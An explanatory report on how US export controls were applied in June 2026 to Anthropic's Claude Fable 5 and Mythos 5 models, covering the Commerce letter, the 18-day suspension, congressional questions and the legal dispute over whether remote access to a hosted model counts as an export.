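# Export licences for frontier AI models, and whether unclear terms drive foreign customers to other providers

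## What is an export licence, and how can an AI model need one?

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person, or to give a foreign person access to it. Governments have long required one for weapons and for dual-use items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as encryption software and advanced computer chips. In June 2026 the United States applied the same requirement to two AI models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were frontier models, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A foreign company that builds its products on an American model therefore has to consider whether the provider will still be allowed to serve it next year, as well as the model's price and quality.

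### How the United States controls dual-use exports

Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment in 1940 and of civilian goods in 1942, and it passed the first comprehensive peacetime controls in 1949. Later statutes kept expiring, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the system going for nearly all of the period from 1994 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gives the president broad authority over dual-use exports and has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the working rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

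BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, applies them to nearly every item in the United States, nearly every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that depend on American technology. This changes little for most exporters, because an item that is "subject to the EAR" needs a licence only if another provision requires one.

American export rules cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Suppose a company in California has trained a model and holds its weights, the numbers that make the model work. If the company sends the weights to a server in Germany, that is an export. If the German recipient forwards them to an office in Singapore, that is a reexport, and American rules still apply because the file is of US origin. If the German recipient hands them to another German firm, that is an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use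 inside one foreign country.

BIS relies on in-country transfers to require licences even when no chip moves. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires an overseas data centre that bought American AI chips for unrestricted customers to get a licence if it later starts supplying large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

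A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. Although nothing leaves the country, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled training code at the California company, the company has in legal terms exported the code to India. BIS's guidance page *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status. Universities and laboratories are familiar with deemed exports. In 2019 BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licences, about 4% of its total caseload. About 44% of them concerned Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service.

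### Lists, end uses and the three usual outcomes

An exporter may need a licence for an item because of what the item is. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control. The exporter looks up the product and then the destination to find out whether a licence is necessary. AI models briefly had their own entry. In January 2025, BIS created number 4E091 for the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights to themselves) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule that contained the entry. It removed the entry in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

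An item can also come under control because of who will use it and for what. These end-use controls, or "catch-all" controls, grew in the early 1990s out of worry about chemical, biological and missile programmes. They let BIS require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer is a weapons programme or a foreign military. The November 2026 data-centre rule covers chips that are on the list, but it is also an end-use control, because the exporter's knowledge of whom the data centre will serve triggers the new requirement.

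A foreign firm can read a control list before it signs a contract. Whether an end-use control applies depends on facts about the buyer and its customers, and on what the seller knows about them, so two people reading the same rule in good faith may disagree.

Exporters who work through these rules most commonly find that they don't need a licence. Sometimes they would need one, but a licence exception applies. This is a published rule that lets an exporter skip the application if it meets stated conditions. For example, the Strategic Trade Authorization exception lets exporters ship many listed items to low-risk countries once the buyer has acknowledged the conditions in writing. If a licence is needed and no exception applies, the exporter must apply for an individual licence.

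BIS has nine days to decide on a licence application or refer it to other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, their appeals must end within 90 days of the application's registration, though time spent on some steps doesn't count, and a dispute that reaches the president has no deadline. If BIS refuses a licence, it must give the legal basis and describe the changes that would let it reconsider, and the applicant can appeal.

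### The is-informed letter

BIS can act faster by telling a particular company that a transaction needs a licence, even though no published rule had required one. Several of the end-use controls contain a clause that allows this, known as an "is informed" clause. BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) shows that these clauses began to accumulate in the sections on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological end uses. Under a similar clause for foreign-made products, BIS may give the notice orally, so long as a signed letter follows within two working days.

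BIS sends the letters to the recipient and does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says they are used fairly regularly in chip controls on China and often precede public rules. On 26 August 2022, the chip designer Nvidia received a letter requiring a licence, effective immediately, for sales to China and Russia of its leading AI chips, the A100 and the forthcoming H100. The requirement became public because Nvidia reported it in a filing to the US securities regulator, which WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022) quoted.

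Congress oversees BIS but knew little more than the public about how the letters worked. That November the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) sent the Commerce Secretary some basic questions. It asked for the legal authority behind the letters and for any written procedures. It also asked whether a recipient had a deadline for applying, whether BIS had one for answering, and whether the recipient had to hand over a full list of its Chinese customers.

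BIS used the letters more widely in 2025. In April it used them to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the earlier limits. Nvidia reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s, according to HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*. In May BIS sent letters to three suppliers of chip-design software: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called these a novel use of the tool because they covered every company in China, while earlier letters had typically named particular entities.

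BIS soon withdrew the software letters. On 2 July it told Cadence that the licence requirement in the company's 23 May letter no longer applied, and Cadence began restoring its customers' access, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The reversal came after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets, so the Chinese customers' access had depended on a trade negotiation they had no part in. The restriction lasted 40 days, and those customers could not have learned from the published regulations when it would start or end.

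Outsiders may not learn who is under such a requirement. After letters in April 2026 restricted supplies to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, the FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, could not establish whether other American manufacturers had received letters or whether the ban might extend to more of Hua Hong's plants. The Anthropic requirement of June 2026 came by the same kind of letter but covered foreign persons of every nationality.

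### What there is to control in an AI model

While the item to control is obvious for a chip, a government restricting exports of an AI model has to choose among several, and each choice affects foreign customers differently.

An export control can cover the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the design of the network that uses them) can run the model without its maker. A control on weights alone would stop the California company from placing a copy in a European data centre, or from letting a French bank run the model on its own machines. It might not stop the same bank from using the model over the internet while it runs on servers in the United States.

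The control can instead apply to know-how, such as training methods, source code and the engineering knowledge for building the next model. Under the EAR, such information counts as "technology", and someone can release it just by talking about it. This kind of control mainly affects foreign employees and research partners, and an ordinary customer might never notice it.

The remaining possibility is that giving foreign customers access to a model counts as an export, which is legally disputed. Most customers use a hosted model, which stays on the provider's servers. They send prompts and receive answers but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, never see the weights, architecture or source code. A government that can require a licence for this access affects every foreign customer of the service at once, including those who never wanted a copy of the model.

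### Why some models can be switched off

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall the weights after that, because each copy is a complete model that runs on its owner's hardware with no connection back to the developer, and each owner can make more copies. The law largely reflects this, since Part 734 generally excludes from the EAR software and technology that someone has made available to the public without restrictions, for instance by posting it on the internet. A government could still try to prevent publication of the next version or restrict the chips needed to run the current one, but neither step would remove the copies people already have.

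By contrast, every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can end a customer's access with a settings change that can take only minutes. On 12 June 2026, the day of the government's letter, Anthropic announced that it had disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The letter concerned only foreign persons, but Anthropic said it could not separate them from everyone else at short notice, so American customers lost access too.

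Many firms fall between these cases because they rent an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of running it themselves. The cloud company can cut them off just as quickly. But because the weights remain public, they can set up the same model with another host, which a user of Fable 5 could not do.

### Software licences and testing before release

A software licence is a contract in which a seller lets a customer use a program, while an export licence is the government's permission for the seller to supply it. A customer with a valid, fully paid contract can lose the service because the seller lacks that permission. BIS classifies licence keys, the codes that unlock a program or renew its use, the same way as the software they unlock. If an export licence requirement arises after the original sale, the next renewal key needs an export licence even though the first key did not.

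Export licensing, which controls who may receive a model, is separate from government testing before release, which examines what the model can do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers work with the US government on the deployment of frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Testing and licensing can look alike to customers abroad. Later in June, another developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and everyone else had to wait. A developer can legally refuse such a request, but supplying a model without a required export licence is an offence.

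### When the terms are unclear

The worry that export controls send customers to foreign competitors is much older than AI. Since 1969, Congress has directed the government to consider whether a comparable product is available from abroad before controlling an American one. Exporters complained at the time, in material before a House subcommittee, that officials would refuse a licence because the American product was better, even though that was why the customer wanted it. They said they would lose the market for good if they had to wait until competitors caught up.

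That complaint was about refusals, after which the customer at least knows it must buy elsewhere or do without. If the government can withdraw a licence, a service that works today may stop tomorrow. A customer can estimate that risk and decide what protection is worth paying for when the grounds for withdrawal are public, but it has no sound basis for an estimate when the terms are in a private letter or too vague to apply. The American model may also be the best one available, and switching to another has costs. When the terms of access are unclear, do foreign customers leave for another provider, keep a second one ready, or stay where they are?

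## What happened when the United States required a licence for two Anthropic models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were two versions of one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and anyone could sign up for it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

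Shortly before requiring the licence, the government considered imposing export controls on Anthropic because the company had given a South Korean telecommunications firm access to Mythos. Officials held off once Anthropic revoked the firm's access, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. They reportedly thought the firm was too closely linked to China (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026).

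### The letter of 12 June

Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and senior officials heard about it within two days of the release. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person wherever located. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the passage. The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

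Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an "is informed" clause in the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce can use when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lawyers dispute whether these powers extend to a model that stays on its maker's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the authority as plausible and the facts as unclear.

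Reporters who saw the letter described its reasons differently. Bloomberg's reporter wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. These accounts could both be accurate if Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires him to find, but not the facts that led him to find it in these two models. That fits Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, in which the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company added that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

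Lutnick told Anthropic to apply through BIS's online portal and mention the letter in its application, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. But press accounts of the letter describe no test that an application would have to pass, no date for a decision and no condition for lifting the requirement. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter.

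The EAR sets deadlines for deciding ordinary licence applications, which might have helped Anthropic if it had applied for a licence. But Commerce eventually ended the restriction by rescinding the letter, and no comparable deadline applied to that. A waiting customer therefore could not have used the published timetable to predict when the restriction would end.

### Why Americans lost access too

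The letter did not require a licence for Americans using Fable 5 in the United States. Anthropic could have tried to keep serving them by blocking connections from abroad, but the letter also covered foreign persons inside the country, including foreign students and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. To comply exactly, the company had to know each user's nationality, and it said it had no reliable way to verify that in real time. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaching it. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's*). That evening Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

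A provider over-complies when it withdraws more service than a rule requires because the rule is unclear or hard to apply exactly. Anthropic's difficulty was mostly in applying the rule. It knew who counted as a foreign person, but it could not identify them in an evening among what it estimated were hundreds of millions of users. A clearer definition would not have helped, though a few weeks' notice might have.

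Officials may also have intended to cut off American users. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by switching it off. Some officials' remarks support this. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Neither remark proves that officials planned a total shutdown, but both are about whether the model should be available at all, and neither mentions users' nationality. If Transformer is right, it made no difference whether a customer was in an allied country.

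### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June, Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for a response by 26 June. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists much of what outsiders could not find out. The table groups the questions by type of uncertainty and shows what each type meant for foreign customers.

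| What was unclear | What the four members asked | What a foreign customer could not judge |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (questions 1 and 2) | Which laws did Commerce rely on? Did it follow the interagency and public-notice steps for controlling an emerging technology? | Whether the order would survive a challenge |
| Evidence (3 and 4) | What facts supported the finding of a military intelligence risk? Who carried out the technical evaluations? | Whether the danger had anything to do with its own use of the model |
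| Who might be next (5 and 12) | Do other models, including open-weight ones, have the same capability? Has any other developer received such a letter, or will one? Will a general rule follow? | Whether another American provider would be safer |
| Warning (6 and 7) | When did officials first raise the concern? Did they ask for a voluntary pause, show the company their evidence and give it a chance to fix the problem? | How much notice to expect next time |
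| The way out (8 to 11) | What are the criteria for rescinding the requirement, restoring public access or granting a licence? How long will each take, and who decides? | How long to plan for |

A foreign customer choosing a provider would most want to know which developer might need a licence next. If officials were reacting to Anthropic's conduct, the customer could protect itself by moving to another American developer. That move would achieve little if officials were reacting to a level of capability, because every American developer would face the same risk once its models reached that level. Nolan reported a partial answer from an unnamed administration official, who said that no other model on the market exceeded the capability level of Mythos, and that any future model crossing that threshold would have to go through the government before release. But there was no published measure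 of the threshold, and a customer could hardly base a five-year contract on an unnamed official's statement to the press.

Commerce did not immediately respond when Duncan asked about the letter, and it is unclear whether the department later answered the four members. On 4 August, five Democratic senators were still asking for much of the same information. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they wanted the standards for judging a model's risk, the legal authorities for restricting access, and the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting a restriction. They also asked what chance an affected company would have to present technical evidence or appeal. Even if Commerce had privately answered the House members by then, the reply would not have helped foreign customers.

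### From a list of approved users to full withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. According to people familiar with the talks, cited in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Anthropic therefore had at least a rough condition to meet, but its customers learned of it only through anonymous sources.

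On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer. He reported "significant progress" and removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, the version ordinary customers had been using.

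The new arrangement mostly replaced a test of nationality with a list of employers. A French engineer working for an American company on the list could now use Mythos 5, but a French company could not. This was far easier for Anthropic to administer, since it only needed to know which organisation each account belonged to. It also made foreign companies wait longest for access, and Semafor reported that many users, including foreign governments and companies, did not know when their access would return.

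Lutnick could revoke permission granted under the June letter. He reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Listed organisations therefore faced uncertainty about the future, but they knew they had access and could start work. Companies abroad faced uncertainty too, and they could not tell how to join the list or what would make joining unnecessary.

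Lutnick also wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but did not publicly explain what made them appropriate. Reddie (2026) observed in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass, and asked how much imperfection is acceptable. Until officials answer that, a developer could greatly improve its safeguards and still not know whether it has done enough to avoid another letter.

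On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, attributing the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials early access to future models that substantially advanced capabilities relevant to national security. It added a stricter filter to Fable 5 that would wrongly flag harmless coding requests more often and pass them to an older model. Still, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately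 clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services from 1 July, and promised to bring it back on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. When the company announced on 30 June that the export controls had been lifted, it said it was still coordinating with the government to give more Glasswing partners, both American and foreign, access to Mythos 5. The next day it announced that access to both models was back, but did not mention the foreign partners. Even after a licence requirement is lifted, some foreign customers may therefore have to wait for an informal approval that no regulation describes.

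The requirement lasted 18 days, so any customer who assumed in mid-June that Fable 5 was permanently unavailable was wrong. The 2025 restriction on Cadence's chip-design software, imposed by letter, lasted 40 days and also ended after negotiation. The Anthropic settlement is evidence that officials will lift such a control, and can do so quickly, when they get the changes they want.

The quick settlement is a poor guide to the next case, though. A customer deciding on 20 June whether to move its work elsewhere did not know that the controls would end ten days later. Anthropic, which negotiated their removal, was valued at about $965 billion and could send a co-founder to meet the Commerce Secretary. A smaller developer might have waited longer. The episode also did not test how customers cope with losing a model they depend on. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms could have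 rebuilt their products around it, and they could go back to Anthropic's older models.

After the withdrawal, the government could still send another letter, a point the law firm Spencer Fane makes in the title of *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plan to go public. Investors and foreign customers both had to guess when officials might next intervene.

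### The government's case

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the June letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Members asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm them, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

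This is a little awkward for the government, because Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts can both be true, since strong safeguards may still leave an unacceptable risk if the model is dangerous enough, and CAISI's view of the safeguards may not have been its view of the whole risk. But outsiders would need to see the assessment to know whether officials reasoned this way.

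Kessler also said that BIS had not put the letter through interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send an is-informed letter. BIS can therefore impose a licence requirement with less review than it needs to grant a licence. Speed is a reasonable argument for this in an emergency, when waiting for four departments to agree could leave a dangerous model online for weeks, but it is a weaker argument for not publishing the reasons and the conditions for lifting the requirement once the model is off. Kessler's answer also leaves open part of the House members' second question, which concerned the emerging-technology law, the other ground Lutnick cited. The members read that law as having its own interagency and public-notice requirements.

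Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, since the June executive order is voluntary. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that developers now know it could use them on anyone who ignores the order's pathway. This gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, but their foreign customers have to worry about how well a provider gets on with officials in Washington, which is very hard to see from outside.

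Other officials put more of the blame on Anthropic. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official thought the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. White House officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them, and Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The source familiar with Anthropic said the company had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had hours, or perhaps a day, of private warning, and its customers had no warning at all.

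Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release, but it wanted officials to use that power under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It called the reported bypass narrow and argued that recalling models over such findings across the industry would essentially halt new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

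Some observers suspected a different motive because of Anthropic's feud with the administration. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security pointed out that Commerce had not explained why it acted against Anthropic's models and no other American developer's. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

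The evidence that the government singled out Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. This weakens the case for the order if those findings were the only reason for it. It matters much less if, as the unnamed official said, officials were worried about what else someone might extract from a model with Mythos's abilities. Later that month, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so their concern was not confined to Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order. Outsiders cannot check whether other AI developers have received similar letters.

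Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the July hearing that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier model releases. He also told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

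## Is giving a foreigner access to a hosted model an export?

The June letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported Fable 5, but ordinary customers abroad only used the model on a server. If such use is not an export, Commerce had no power to require a licence for it. To defend the whole order in court, the department would have to show that a model is an item it can control, that using the model remotely counts as exporting or releasing it, and that the powers Lutnick cited apply to every country.

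### Is a model "technology"?

The EAR cover goods, software and technology. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, and the regulations apply a similar test, according to Mayer Brown. A jet engine's blueprint qualifies, for example, because a factory needs it to build the engine. Anyone classifying something as technology therefore has to identify another item that it is needed for.

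Source code and weights meet this test fairly easily, because engineers need the training code to develop the model and anyone running it needs its weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control. But a control on weights alone would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who could fix the problem that worried the government.

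Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown found that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone sold AI models like these.

The letter also did not identify the item that Fable 5 was supposed to be necessary for. Hacking software is the obvious candidate, but people wrote it for decades without Fable 5, so the model is not necessary for it even if it makes the work much easier. If "necessary" meant only "very helpful", a general-purpose model would count as technology for almost everything people make.

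Calling the model software would avoid this difficulty, but it would weaken the order inside the United States. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. If a court treated Fable 5 like object code, a foreign student in Boston could use it without anyone needing a licence.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government would have a better argument if it treated the model's answers as the technology. An answer that explains how to build a working cyberweapon might well be information necessary for developing one, and the provider has clearly released it to the user. This also matches what officials said they feared. However, the argument covers only dangerous answers, not, for example, a contract summary for a French bank. To justify stopping all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous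 answers, which the company disputed. The letter also wasn't framed this way. Harvard Law Review points out that it named no category of answers and no controlled items that the answers would help someone make.

### Does the user receive the model?

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises three advisory opinions in which BIS answered companies' questions about cloud services. In 2009 BIS concluded that if a customer uses rented computing power to produce controlled technical data and then sends the data abroad, the customer, not the provider, is the exporter. In 2011 it added that the provider needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can access customers' data on its network. In 2014 it decided that letting customers use finished software online is not an export of the software as long as they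 don't download it.

The 2014 opinion addresses the situation closest to using a hosted model, and on its face it favours the customer. Someone using Fable 5 runs a program in the cloud and downloads no part of it. The software industry has relied on all three opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June 2026.

BIS has some room to distinguish these opinions. Each rests on particular facts, and Latham & Watkins note that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. An online accounting program gives customers back their own figures, rearranged, while a model can give them technical knowledge they never had. BIS could fairly say it had no such service in mind in 2014. But this supports only the argument about dangerous answers, not the argument that the user has received the model.

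Two rules from 2016 make it harder to show that giving a foreigner access to a hosted model is an export. In one, BIS explained that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology to anyone. In the other, it allowed companies to keep unclassified controlled technology on most foreign servers without exporting it, provided they encrypt it properly and don't give a foreign person the means to decrypt it. Both rules depend on whether the foreigner can actually read the technology, and a Fable 5 user cannot read the weights.

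Commerce would probably reply that users can extract the model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to object code, which a skilled person can laboriously turn back into something like source code. BIS nevertheless leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule, so the possibility of extraction alone has not been enough to trigger the rule in the past. Distillation also takes so many questions that it is a better reason for licensing bulk users than for licensing everyone who opens an account.

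### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power. The sponsors mainly worried that Chinese companies barred from buying advanced American chips could rent them in data centres elsewhere. BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced the House bill, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said BIS had no authority to require a licence in such cases.

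Mayer Brown infer that the June letter assumed a power Congress was still deciding whether to grant. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because the bill shows what lawmakers believed in 2026, while a court would have to interpret an Act from 2018. In the floor debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Amo said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, so the government could argue that the bill would spell out a power BIS already has.

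The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is much narrower than the House version, and the difference matters to customers in allied countries.

| | June 2026 letter | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Two named models | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Kind of access | Export, reexport, transfer or release, applied to all use of the models | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
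| Which foreigners | All, including those in the United States | All | Governments, companies and people of a few named countries, including China |
| Risk the government must find | Unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None stated | None | Ten years after enactment |

The House bill would probably have supported the June letter, once the Commerce Secretary had made the required finding. The Senate bill would not have, because Fable 5 was not on the control list, Anthropic was selling a finished service rather than rented infrastructure, and a French bank is not from one of the named countries. Even some supporters seem to have been confused about which version they were voting on. Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, assured the House that remote access meant access by people from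 Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text before members referred to "a foreign person".

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, after an earlier version it passed in September 2024 stalled in the Senate. The bill went to the Senate banking committee and was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In July lawmakers moved to put three other China-focused export measures into the annual defence bill, but not this one (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS has separately restricted China's remote access to computing through the November 2026 chip rule (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*).

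### Can the two legal grounds cover the whole world?

Lutnick's first ground, the power over emerging technologies in section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, suits a worldwide requirement because it depends on the technology rather than the destination. But Commerce would first have to establish that the model is technology, which raises difficulties. The four House members' procedural objection would also apply.

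The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, so the model need not be an emerging technology. But BIS must find a military-intelligence risk involving a defined set of countries, which includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought this finding had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do in cyberattacks, but found no precedent for using this ground against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

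The government can defend an order that reaches beyond the listed countries. Diversion often runs through third countries, and a hosted model makes it easy because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account while posing as a designer in Lisbon. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so an order limited to the listed countries might not have stopped anyone. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the related argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a careful government stops the release first and settles the technical merits later.

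That is a fair defence of a short emergency order, but it is less convincing for a requirement that had no end date and also covered Anthropic's own engineers, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted those engineers two weeks later, so a narrower order was evidently possible given more time to draft it.

Both grounds let Commerce control exports of an item, but neither expands what counts as an export, so neither settles whether access to a hosted model is one. Treating access as an export seems the weakest part of the government's case, and Harvard Law Review calls the idea that a prompt and its answer release the model "a considerable stretch".

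If the government lost in court, it would still have other tools. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, because the emergency-powers law behind them applies to more than exports. But that law bars controls on "informational materials", and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. Commerce could also define the dangerous capability in a published rule, using a holding category on the control list, as Mayer Brown suggests. Such a rule would settle what the item is, but not whether using it remotely is an export.

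### Legion LegalTech v. United States

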